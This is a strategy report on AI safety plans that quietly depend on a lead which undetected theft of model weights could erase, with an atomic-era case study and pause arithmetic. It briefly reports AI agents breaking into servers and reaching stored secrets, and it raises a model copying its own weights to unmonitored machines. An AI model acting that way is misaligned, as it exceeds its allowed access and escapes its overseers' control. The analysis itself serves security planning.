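# Designing AI safety strategies that survive an unknown loss of lead

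## What an AI lead is and how it can be lost unnoticed

An AI lead is the gap between the company or country with the most capable artificial intelligence and its closest rival. Writers usually measure it in months. A six-month lead means that the rival is now where the leader was six months ago. Many proposals for developing advanced AI safely use some of this lead. A developer six months ahead could spend three months testing a new model, fixing its faults, or simply waiting, and still be ahead.

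That reasoning assumes that the front-runner is ahead. If a rival secretly copies the front-runner's best model, it closes much of the gap without building a model of its own. The front-runner may go on planning as before, because a model is stored as computer files and copying them leaves the originals in place.

### Weights, training, inference and compute

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, is a very long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights during training, a computer runs the calculation on a piece of text, compares the result with the words that really came next, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later in training, developers use similar adjustments to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Then they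 fix the weights and save them to disk. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A large training run uses huge numbers of chips for weeks or months. Inference can run on a small fraction of that number, but running thousands of copies of a model in parallel also takes many chips.

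This difference makes the weights worth stealing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, treats acquiring the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes security researchers at the policy institute RAND, who make the more careful claim that in some cases, but not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the files in the range of terabytes, but adds that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing for the owner to notice.

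### What a lead consists of

A better model is the most visible part of an AI lead. The lead also includes the chips for training the next model, the developer's unpublished methods (how to prepare the data, how to keep a big training run stable, which promising ideas failed), and the people who know how to use all of this.

Opinions have shifted about which part of an AI lead matters most. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reflect on several years of running a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. In 2019 they saw talent concentrating at DeepMind, where a critical mass of strong researchers made breakthroughs that attracted others. By 2024 they regarded compute as a dominant factor. Rich firms were buying all the chips they could get, and it seemed that start-ups might need a large partner to stay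 in the race.

A thief who copies the weights takes the model whole, and takes rather little of the rest.

### What a stolen copy gives and what it does not

A rival with enough chips to run a copy of the model can use it to write code or search for security holes as soon as the software around it works. The copy also includes safeguards, but they may not last long because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, many of them are in the weights, and anyone who has the file can train them away.

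Stealing a model threatens a lead mainly by speeding up the thief's own research. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives the example of a company whose unreleased internal model makes its AI research go five times as fast. A lagging country that steals this model can use it the same way and might leapfrog the company, though it would get the full fivefold speed only with matching chips. Banerjee sees much less point in stealing a model already on sale, particularly if models that anyone may download are only a couple of months behind.

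Copying a model does not give the thief the chips to run it at scale. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the infrastructure and scale to match the owner's prices. The stolen file also contains little of the developer's know-how. It reveals the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but not how the developer arrived at the numbers. Banerjee allows one exception, a model trained on the company's internal documents, since the thief could ask it about them. He also remarks that an intruder good enough to reach the weights has probably taken the research notes as well. This second point seems more important, and it makes it risky to plan as if the thief had only the model.

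Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the staff who built it or their next model, so the copy falls behind as the owner develops better models, unless the thief can steal those too. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which is believable if the rival has plenty of chips and good researchers. If the rival has fewer of these, the leader is no longer the only one able to run the stolen model but may still be the only one able to build the next.

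### Who knows about the loss

What a theft does to the leader's plans depends on who knows about it.

| Situation | The facts | What the leader believes | What the leader probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | Nobody else has the weights | It is ahead | Spends part of the lead on caution |
| Known loss | A rival has a copy and both sides know it | A rival can run its model | Makes a new plan |
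| Suspected loss | There are signs of a break-in and no proof | It may or may not be ahead | Investigates, hedges, perhaps speeds up |
| Unnoticed theft | A rival has a copy and only the rival knows | It is ahead | Spends part of the lead on caution |

A leader might also discover a theft and keep the discovery secret. This report treats that case as a known loss because the leader is still planning with accurate information.

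Losing a lead is bad, but a leader that knows about the loss can respond by tightening security, bargaining with the rival, or hurrying, though hurrying has dangers of its own. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the near future, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the episode for the sprint to copy and scale the system after the leak. A leader that wrongly concludes that a rival has its model may do similar harm by dropping its precautions and racing unnecessarily.

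An unnoticed theft changes nothing the leader can see, so the leader acts on a false belief about its lead, and nothing in its records prompts it to stop. Let *L* be the true lead in months, *B* the lead the leader believes it has, and *d* the length of a pause during which the rival keeps working at the leader's previous pace. The leader chooses *d* to be smaller than *B*, but it stays ahead only if *d* is smaller than *L*. A theft that everyone knows about lowers both *B* and *L*, while an unnoticed theft lowers only *L*. Suppose *B* is six months, the pause is three, and a theft has cut *L* to one. The leader ends the pause two months behind while believing it is three months ahead. A pause meant to improve safety has put the rival in front, and the leader makes its next decision with the same five-month error.

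A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm the state diplomatically and lead laboratories to tighten security, so the attacker might get only one chance. Banerjee also describes how a developer could detect theft by training its model to give a hidden response only to a secret passphrase, then typing that passphrase into any suspicious system. This test does not work if the state runs the copy only inside its own research centres, where the developer cannot access it.

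Detecting the break-in itself is no easier, at least against the strongest attackers. AI Frontiers describes state espionage organisations of more than a thousand people that can run operations for years and combine hacking with recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware before it arrives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A government could therefore, in principle, know of a theft that the company has not detected, and the company's plan would still rest on a wrong estimate of its lead.

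### Secret theft in a race simulation

There is little evidence on how secret thefts play out, and the most direct source is a game, Intelligence Rising, run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies, and may take some of their actions in secret. The study covers 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Its three senior facilitators call the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games", but they give no count. The thefts were often secret, and victims were frequently surprised late in the game to learn that their failure to secure their systems might have undone everything they had achieved. Theft was most often decisive when one alliance led in hacking ability and the other in AI research, a combination that the facilitators call surprisingly common late in the game.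 A theft in the last turn could overturn the race with hardly any time left to react. These findings rest on the facilitators' recollections of a game in which dice determine whether an attack succeeds. They are decent evidence that people who are given the option will steal and that intelligent people playing the leader will underrate the danger, but they are no evidence of how long a real theft would stay hidden.

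### The record in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. None has been publicly confirmed since, although several break-ins have come to light at the two companies a thief would most likely choose. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years.

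In August 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* reported that OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had run code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. It said they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Secrets in this sense are usually passwords and access keys, so the seriousness of such an episode depends on what they open. Banerjee's list of possible thieves includes the model itself, which could copy its own weights to unmonitored computers. Planners should probably treat this separately from theft by a rival, because a runaway copy has no government behind it and no chips of its own.

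On September 30 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), prosecutors have charged one of the company's engineers with planting it to capture sensitive conversations, and the case is still before the court. OpenAI said that it had "no indications" of the employee improperly accessing or copying out model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone is poorly suited to stealing terabytes of model weights, but it can pick up unpublished methods and plans, which are also part of a lead. A leak of those is even harder to notice than a copied file.

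In October the security start-up Cathedral itself announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access. The news digest AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers saw material including meeting notes, pay and job-offer details and internal messages. It also reports Anthropic's statements that they did not reach customer conversations, source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral came forward.

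These statements are credible as far as they go. Business systems are usually much easier to enter than the servers that hold the weights, and an attacker who gets to the pay records in half a day has not shown that the weights are within reach. Still, a company that has suffered an unnoticed theft could honestly say that it has no indications of one. The detail about monitoring is only partly reassuring. Anthropic caught some of the activity, but the people behind it then filed a report, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

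The loss of American advantage with the most public evidence is through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation transfers part of a model's ability but not its weights. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. AI Frontiers mentions an earlier suspected case, in which OpenAI suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its R1 model this way. The committees speak of "stolen intelligence", but unlike copying a file, distillation requires sending questions through the owner's own service, so the owner has a chance of seeing them.

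### How large the lead is

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, varies by skill. The committees say the customary assumption that Chinese models are six months behind is no longer safe in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute. The committees are making a case for action, and a match in one skill does not make two models equal, but cyberattack skill is what someone trying to steal model weights would want.

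Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expects the gap to grow, with Chinese models perhaps falling up to nine months behind. Ahmed attributes this to American export controls on chips, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. This forecast and the committees' warning can both be right, since a country can catch up in hacking this autumn and fall behind overall next year.

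The gap between open-weight models and the frontier gives a rough estimate of how much time a rival would gain by stealing a model. A rival who can already download a model about six months behind the frontier would gain about six months by stealing the best released model. Stealing a more advanced model that its owner has kept in-house would gain the rival more time, but published gaps don't include this extra gain because they compare only released models.

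Stealing weights does not narrow the gap in compute between the United States and China. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen American model would have to run it on the chips it already has, taking them away from its own training runs. Ahmed's forecast gives some idea of the compute gap's effect in months, though chips are only part of the cause and nine months is the upper figure.

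## Checking a plan for hidden reliance on the lead

Planners who accept that a rival may secretly have their best model still need to find out which parts of their plan would fail if it did. Some are easy to spot, such as a stated assumption that the developer is a year ahead. Others look like ordinary good practice. A developer that tests each model for three months before release is also relying on its lead, even if there is nothing about rivals in its testing rules.

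The procedure below checks a plan line by line for such steps. It is original to this report and has so far been tried only on the historical case later in this section.

### The procedure

The check starts with a list of what the planners will do, in order, with one action to a line. Waiting and choosing not to do something both count as actions. For example, if the planners set aside no money for emergency repairs because they expect to own the only dangerous model, that choice belongs on the list.

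A planner can find hidden reliance on the lead by completing the sentence "this works only if no rival can ..." for each measure in the plan. For three months of testing before release, the sentence might end "overtake us in three months". For a rule that only approved customers may use the model, it might end "run the model without asking us". Some measures, such as keeping a record of every employee who opens the weights, are useful whatever a rival can do.

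The planner then rereads the list from the top, supposing that one rival stole the model three months ago and nobody on the planner's side knows. At each line, the planner asks what the rival would be doing with the model by then. No line may contain a response to the theft, because the planner sees exactly what they would have seen without it.

The rereading will show that some steps work just as well despite the theft. Others lose their benefit, leaving the planner about as well off as if they had skipped the step, apart from the wasted effort. These can usually stay in the plan, since they still help if no theft has happened. The remaining steps leave the planner worse off than if they had skipped them, so they need a redesign, or at least a good argument for keeping them.

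Three months is a judgement that isn't based on data. In that time the rival can get the model running and put it to work, and the owner has probably not yet replaced it with a much better one. A plan with long waits is worth rereading a second time with a year in place of three months.

### Five kinds of reliance

The endings written beside the lines tend to fall into five groups. The examples here are invented.

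**Time.** A developer that writes "We will test the model for three months before releasing it" believes it has months to spare. The tests are still useful if a rival has a copy of the model, because they will find the same faults. The harm comes from what the rival does during those months, and its size depends on what the developer stops doing. A developer that delays a release but keeps training the next model mostly loses sales, while one that also stops training loses ground to the rival, as in the earlier example of a three-month pause.

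**Denial.** "We will keep this model in-house because it is too good at designing pathogens." The developer believes that only it can run the model. After a theft, the main effect is that this step loses some of its benefit, though it still keeps the model from everyone except the thief. It does harm indirectly if other people relax because of it. For example, a health agency might put off buying equipment to detect new diseases because it thinks nobody outside the company has such a model.

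**First use.** A plan might say, "Makers of operating systems will get the model six weeks early, so that they can repair the flaws it finds." This works as intended if defenders repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. If a rival has had the model for three months, the repairs come late, but each still closes a hole, so the step loses only part of its benefit. However, a repair does not remove an intruder who has already got in. The step does harm if the owners of a repaired system assume it is clean and stop looking for intruders.

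A plan may include a bargaining step such as "Once we are clearly ahead, we will propose a joint slowdown." If the planner has lost the lead without knowing it, but the rival knows, the planner is bluffing without realising it. At best, the offer fails. The step does harm if the planner turns down reasonable terms while waiting for a stronger position, or makes concessions in return for the rival's promise not to build a model it already has.

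**Knowledge.** A plan may include a rule such as "If a rival comes within two months of us, we will end the pause." After an unnoticed theft, this rule never comes into effect. It can still do harm by making other steps acceptable, because a board that would have refused an open-ended pause may agree to one with this rule attached. The safest way to review such a plan is to cross out the rule before rereading the rest.

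A single line can belong to several groups. The pause rule just quoted relies on time as well as knowledge.

### American atomic planning, 1945 to 1950

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its officials knew the monopoly would end but disagreed about when. They did not know how much information the Soviet Union had already stolen, so their situation was close to the one supposed in the rereading, in which a rival has the secret and nobody knows.

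In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb had exploded, a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned the government that it was foolish to hope secrecy could protect the country "for more than a few years" (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The basic physics was common knowledge, Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940, and the Americans who knew the rest would scatter to universities once the war ended. The West could not count on controlling the supply of uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had some of its own. The committee guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

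Even this committee relied on the lead at one point. It argued that if international control proved impossible, the United States should put off showing the bomb to the world, because its lead would grow while other nations entered the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". This is time reliance, and it assumed that the Soviets were still guessing. The committee recognized that information might leak during a postponement, but it raised this only for the case in which the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

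The Soviets had sources inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and built the bomb. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) count four wartime spies there. British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, after the Soviet test, and the FBI found David Greenglass that summer. The public learned of Theodore Hall only in 1995, when the American government released decoded Soviet cables. Oscar Seborer, an army engineer who was present at the first test explosion, stayed hidden in FBI files for decades. Historians disagree about how much he gave away, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) disputes the suggestion that he did the most damage. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

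Steury's (2005) *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* describes American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb becoming more precise and less accurate over time. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr found the mid-1953 date again in a CIA paper of 20 September. Eleven days before that paper, in a memo that Foreign Policy has highlighted, the agency's director had told President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

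In a June 1947 summary, the analysts' worst case assumed that the Soviets would progress toward a bomb as fast as the Americans had. This gave January 1950 as "the absolute lower limit", but the Soviets tested a bomb four months earlier. The analysts had not accounted for stolen information speeding up the Soviets' work. According to Steury, they held until at least July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

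They also put great trust in denying the Soviets uranium. The United States and Britain had bought control of the rich foreign ores, and export rules restricted the equipment for processing them. This did handicap the Soviets, whose ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. But the analysts concluded that the shortage cancelled out any help from spies or German scientists, and they held to this despite good evidence against it. From late 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to separate uranium metal from its ore. The works was soon sending 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough for perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the Soviets' known reserves could supply. The analysts believed the pre-war geological surveys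 instead, but the Soviets were by then mining usable ore in the Urals.

Of the war plans, Bushwacker, drawn up in 1948 for an imagined war in 1952, relied most openly on the atomic monopoly. *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) recounts that the planners assumed the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. Anyone checking the plan would have found that assumption at once.

Other plans need a closer reading. Trojan, the 1949 version of the first plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved, called for 133 atomic bombs on 70 industrial centres, with the first strike on the ninth day of the war. Most of the bombers would fly from bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The nine-day wait depended on the American monopoly on the bomb. Bases within reach of Soviet aircraft could probably survive nine days of ordinary bombing, but a Soviet Union with even a few atomic bombs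 might have destroyed them before the first American strike. The threat of atomic retaliation did not depend on the monopoly, and it remained American policy long after 1949.

Reliance on the bomb would have been slowest to undo in the budget. Atomic bombers cost far less than an army, and after the war nobody wanted to pay for an army. One set of planners counted 17 Western divisions against 113 Soviet ones, plus 84 from Soviet allies, and looked to the bomb to make up the difference. In May 1948 Truman asked for a war plan without atomic weapons, in case an international agreement banned them or the public would not accept their use. *The Formative Years*, an official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, records that two months later Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave that plan low priority and the atomic plan top priority. When the National Security Council, the president's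 advisory body on defence and foreign policy, discussed a review of atomic policy in May 1948, the Air Force secretary welcomed it because "it would show how much we must rely on the bomb". His senior officers were less keen because they feared a full study might restrict their plans.

Officials also frequently debated whether to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. On the rereading, this is the most dangerous item on the list, because the case for a preventive strike depends entirely on the other side being unable to reply in kind, and an unnoticed Soviet bomb would have made that false.

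According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman also expected the atomic monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react against it. United Nations talks on controlling atomic weapons had been deadlocked since 1946.

One part of American policy, the detection of foreign atomic explosions, did not depend on the atomic monopoly. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the air force responsible for a detection system. An interim network was running routinely by spring 1949, when the official estimate still put the first Soviet bomb at least a year away.

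The Soviet Union tested its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska with special filters picked up radioactive debris. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. More flights followed. The Americans warned the British that the air mass would pass north of Scotland, and the British sent up their own aircraft before their next routine flight, which was due on 14 September. The US Navy analysed rainwater that it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. An air force contractor and Los Alamos examined samples separately and reached matching results. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

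Burr writes that the announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test and had wanted to keep theirs secret to avoid spurring the Americans on. Without the filters, American planners would probably have kept planning around the 1953 date. The network corrected their false belief within a month because its builders had not waited for analysts to expect a test, though it could not show who had stolen what, or that a Soviet bomb was close.

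Once the loss was known, American plans changed quickly. According to *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the National Security Council ordered a report on US security objectives in January 1950. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, covers the 31 January decision on developing a thermonuclear bomb. The review known as NSC 68 followed in April and called for massive military spending. Some of the reaction overestimated the Soviet threat. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, but at the end of 1951 they had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

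**International control.** The other element that mostly passes the check is a proposal that nobody put into effect. In March 1946 five consultants to the State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They began by accepting that the American monopoly, which they traced to knowledge and physical facilities, "can not last". They proposed that an international authority take over the uranium supply and the plants that made bomb material. If a country seized a plant, the others would see it and have time to respond. The consultants rejected inspection alone because inspectors could not police nations that were still competing.

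Spies at Los Alamos would have done little damage to this scheme. Barnard and colleagues thought that theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps nothing significant, and that a major programme lasting many years would still lie ahead. A country that knew how to build a bomb would still have needed ore and plants. The scheme had other weak points. The authority would have needed a reliable survey of the world's uranium, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were using. The consultants also relied on the lead when they assured American readers that, if the plan broke down midway, the United States would be in a favourable position because its plants would still be on its own soil.

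Applying the rereading to each element gives these results.

| Element of American planning | Kind of reliance | With the secret already stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about the bomb's design | Denial | Loses its benefit against the Soviets |
| Buying up rich uranium ore | Denial | Still slows the rival, since spies cannot supply ore |
| The mid-1953 estimate | Knowledge | Does harm, because other plans depend on the date |
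| A plan for 1952 with no Soviet bomb | Denial | Does harm if war comes |
| First strike on the ninth day | Time | Does harm if the bases are gone by then |
| Small conventional forces | Denial | Does harm, and takes years to correct |
| A preventive attack | First use | Does the most harm of all |
| Expecting concessions from Stalin | Bargaining | Loses its benefit, or does harm if it delays a deal |
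| Long-range detection | None | Works |
| International control of ore and plants | Time, in the transition only | Mostly works |

The uranium row shows a limit of the method. Control of the ore did not depend on keeping the design secret, so assuming the design was stolen barely affects that row. The analysts overestimated how scarce uranium was in the Soviet Union, and to catch that mistake they would have had to take the calcium shipments seriously.

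### Where the comparison with AI fails

Soviet spies stole a bomb design, but building the bomb still took mines, reactors and years of industrial work, so even an excellent theft saved only a year or two. Copied AI weights are a finished product, so a rival that already has chips might be able to use them within days or weeks. If the United States had paused its bomb work for six months in 1946, it would probably have lost little, even with the spying. An AI developer that paused for as long could lose its whole lead.

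Barnard and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and facilities still helps, with chips in place of plants. A plan that depends on a rival being short of chips holds up better in the rereading than one that depends on secrecy. The assumed shortage may still be wrong, as the belief in Soviet uranium shortages was, so the planners should state what evidence they have about the rival's chips and what would change their minds.

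The loss of an AI lead is also much harder to detect. The Soviets could not prove their bomb worked without an open-air test, which spread debris across an ocean. A rival can test a stolen model inside a closed data centre and leave nothing for an aircraft to collect. AI planners should therefore not expect evidence like the debris collected on the flight of 3 September 1949 to show them that they have lost their lead.

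A stolen model also speeds up its new owner's research, which a stolen bomb design could do only narrowly, and it goes out of date much faster than a bomb. The atomic case is therefore a poor guide to how long anything will take, but a better one to the mistakes capable people make about a rival they cannot see, such as assuming that the rival will follow the same timetable as they do.

### How the check goes wrong

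The most common mistake is probably to count only the steps that mention rivals as relying on the lead. A reviewer who searched the American plans for references to a Soviet bomb would have found Bushwacker's assumption but missed the nine-day wait and the small army. In an AI plan, the reviewer would find the rule about a rival coming within two months but miss the testing period, the hiring plan that brings in security staff next year, and the decision to leave emergency repairs out of the budget. This is why the sentence about what no rival can do belongs beside every line, including routine ones.

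Reviewers can also weaken the supposition without noticing. The 1947 analysts did this when they imagined a fast rival instead of one with stolen secrets. Someone reviewing an AI safety plan might suppose that the rival has the weights but not the owner's research notes, or might let the planner find out about the theft. Reviewers should delete notes such as "we would speed up at this point" or "we would call the government", because they imply that someone in the imagined plan knows about the theft.

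It helps if someone who did not write the plan does the rereading. Better still, someone can play a rival who has the list and three months of access, and write down what they would do at each line. Leaders in the race simulations described earlier were surprised, which suggests why this is worth the effort.

The check covers only beliefs about rivals. The 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs and assumed that a large number were ready, because secrecy rules kept the planners from learning that the United States had nine. Rereading the plan with a better-armed Soviet Union in mind would not have revealed that mistake. AI planners can make the same kind of mistake about their own side, for instance by counting on chips that another part of the company has already promised to customers.

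Finally, a reviewer may wrongly treat every marked step as one to delete. Three months of testing may be the right choice even though it does harm if a rival has the model, because the chance of that may be small and an untested model may be very dangerous. The list shows which steps a theft would damage, but before deciding which to change, a planner also needs to estimate how likely it is that a theft has happened and how many months of lead it would erase.

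## Estimating what an unnoticed theft would cost

The likelihood of an unnoticed theft is mostly guesswork, because there are no confirmed cases to base an estimate on. The size of the loss is easier to estimate. A few lines of arithmetic give a rough answer and show which facts about the rival matter most.

### The gap after a pause

Let *G* be the leader's lead in months, *T* the length of a pause in months, and *f* the rival's speed as a share of the leader's normal speed. At *f* = 0.25, the rival needs four months to make the progress the leader makes in one. During the pause, the leader makes no progress and the rival advances by *fT*, so the gap at the end is *G* − *fT*.

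If the rival has copied the leader's current model, the two are level when the pause starts, and the gap at the end is −*fT*, which means the leader is behind. If the leader has made *a* months of progress since the theft, the gap at the end is *a* − *fT*.

Suppose a leader with a six-month lead pauses for four months while its rival advances at a quarter of the leader's usual speed. Without a theft, the leader ends the pause five months ahead. If the rival has stolen a current copy, the leader ends the pause one month behind. If the stolen copy is two months old, the leader ends it one month ahead.

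The rival may come to exceed a quarter of the leader's speed, because it can use a stolen model in its own research. In Banerjee's example of a fivefold speed-up, an equally good rival with as many chips as the owner would go from *f* = 0.2 to *f* = 1. The earlier example of a three-month pause assumed that same speed. The table repeats the calculation for two faster rivals. The inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

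| Rival's speed *f* | No theft | Current copy | Copy two months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +5.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | +4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | +2.4 | −3.6 | −1.6 |

Comparing figures within one row understates the loss if the theft also speeds up the rival. If stealing the current model raises the rival's speed from 0.25 to 0.9, the leader moves from +5.0 to −3.6 months, a loss of 8.6 months from a six-month lead. In general, a theft immediately reduces the lead by *G* − *a* months, and the pause reduces it further by the rival's gain in speed multiplied by the length of the pause.

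The time the leader needs to catch up after the pause also depends on the rival's speed. Once back at full speed, the leader gains 1 − *f* months on the rival every month. At *f* = 0.25 it makes up its one-month deficit in about six weeks, but at *f* = 0.9 it needs three years to make up 3.6 months.

The biggest jump within any row of the table is the six months between no theft and a current copy, so exclusivity is worth having. But once it is lost, the age of the stolen copy and the rival's speed determine whether the leader ends up behind, and for how long. A rival with an older copy catches up after *a*/*f* months of pause. With a two-month-old copy, that is eight months for the slowest rival in the table and just over two for the fastest. A rival's speed depends largely on its chips, which is why the American advantage in compute matters so much to a plan that has to survive a theft.

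Two mistakes would make the copy look older than it is. The first is to assume that the thief leaves the model unchanged. If it stole the model three months ago and has since improved it at half the leader's speed, the gap is 1.5 months, not three. The second is to assume that the theft happened only once. An intruder who is still inside the network can take each new model as it appears, which keeps *a* close to zero.

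The same arithmetic applies if the leader slows to a share *p* of its normal speed instead of stopping. The gap at the end is then *a* + (*p* − *f*)*T*, so it does not shrink as long as the leader is at least as fast as the rival. The formulas compare only the best model on each side and leave out how many copies each side can run.

### Two worlds and one average

Suppose the leader in the first row thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has its current model. Its average gap after the pause is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2 months, but the leader will actually be either five months ahead or one month behind, and it cannot tell which.

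The usual way to choose under uncertainty is by expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. A planner could instead set a minimum acceptable result, rule out every option that could fall below it with or without a theft, and take the best remaining option. The table below compares the two rules using invented scores out of 100, which combine how well the leader has tested its model with its position after the pause. In the theft case, the rival has a current copy of the model and works at half the leader's speed.

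| Option | No theft | Unnoticed theft | Average at 10% chance of theft | Average at 30% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 40 | 30 | 39 | 37 |
| Two-month pause | 70 | 50 | 68 | 64 |
| Four-month pause | 90 | 0 | 81 | 63 |

The four-month pause is best if nobody has stolen anything. After a theft, the four-month pause leaves the leader two months behind, which this planner considers a disaster, while the two-month pause leaves the leader one month behind, which the planner thinks is recoverable.

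The four-month pause has the higher expected value if the chance of theft is 10%, but at 30% the two-month pause is ahead by one point. The two are equal at about 29%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unnoticed theft well enough to know whether it is above or below that. A planner who requires at least 40 points in every case chooses the two-month pause whatever the probability. If no theft has happened, that pause scores 20 points less than the four-month one.

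The floor ignores probability, so a planner who applied it to a one-in-a-thousand theft would give up 20 points for very little. If the planner imagines enough bad worlds, no option will pass. Expected value can also account for disasters if the planner scores them honestly. If being two months behind should score −200 instead of zero, the four-month pause averages 61 at a 10% chance of theft, which is below the two-month pause. A floor makes most sense when the leader could not undo the outcome and the probability is as uncertain as it is here.

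### What rivals know about each other

The arithmetic assumes the rival moves at a fixed speed, but a real rival responds to what the leader does, and the leader responds to what it thinks the rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, usually looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own.

Most of the game theory of AI races goes back to a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges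 from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, a strong team can take full precautions and still win. The formulas then give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows any capability, 33% when each knows its own and 42% when both know both. They were surprised that more knowledge could raise the risk, and called this "the curse of too much information".

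A team that knows only its own strength takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If the teams know each other's strength, the front-runner sets its safety to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. But the risk can also be lower when teams know each other's strength. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, it is 67% in that case and 78% when they know only their own.

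In this model the slightest advantage guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart feel less pressure, while those that are close drop their precautions to win. In the example they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about six, and safer when it is below that.

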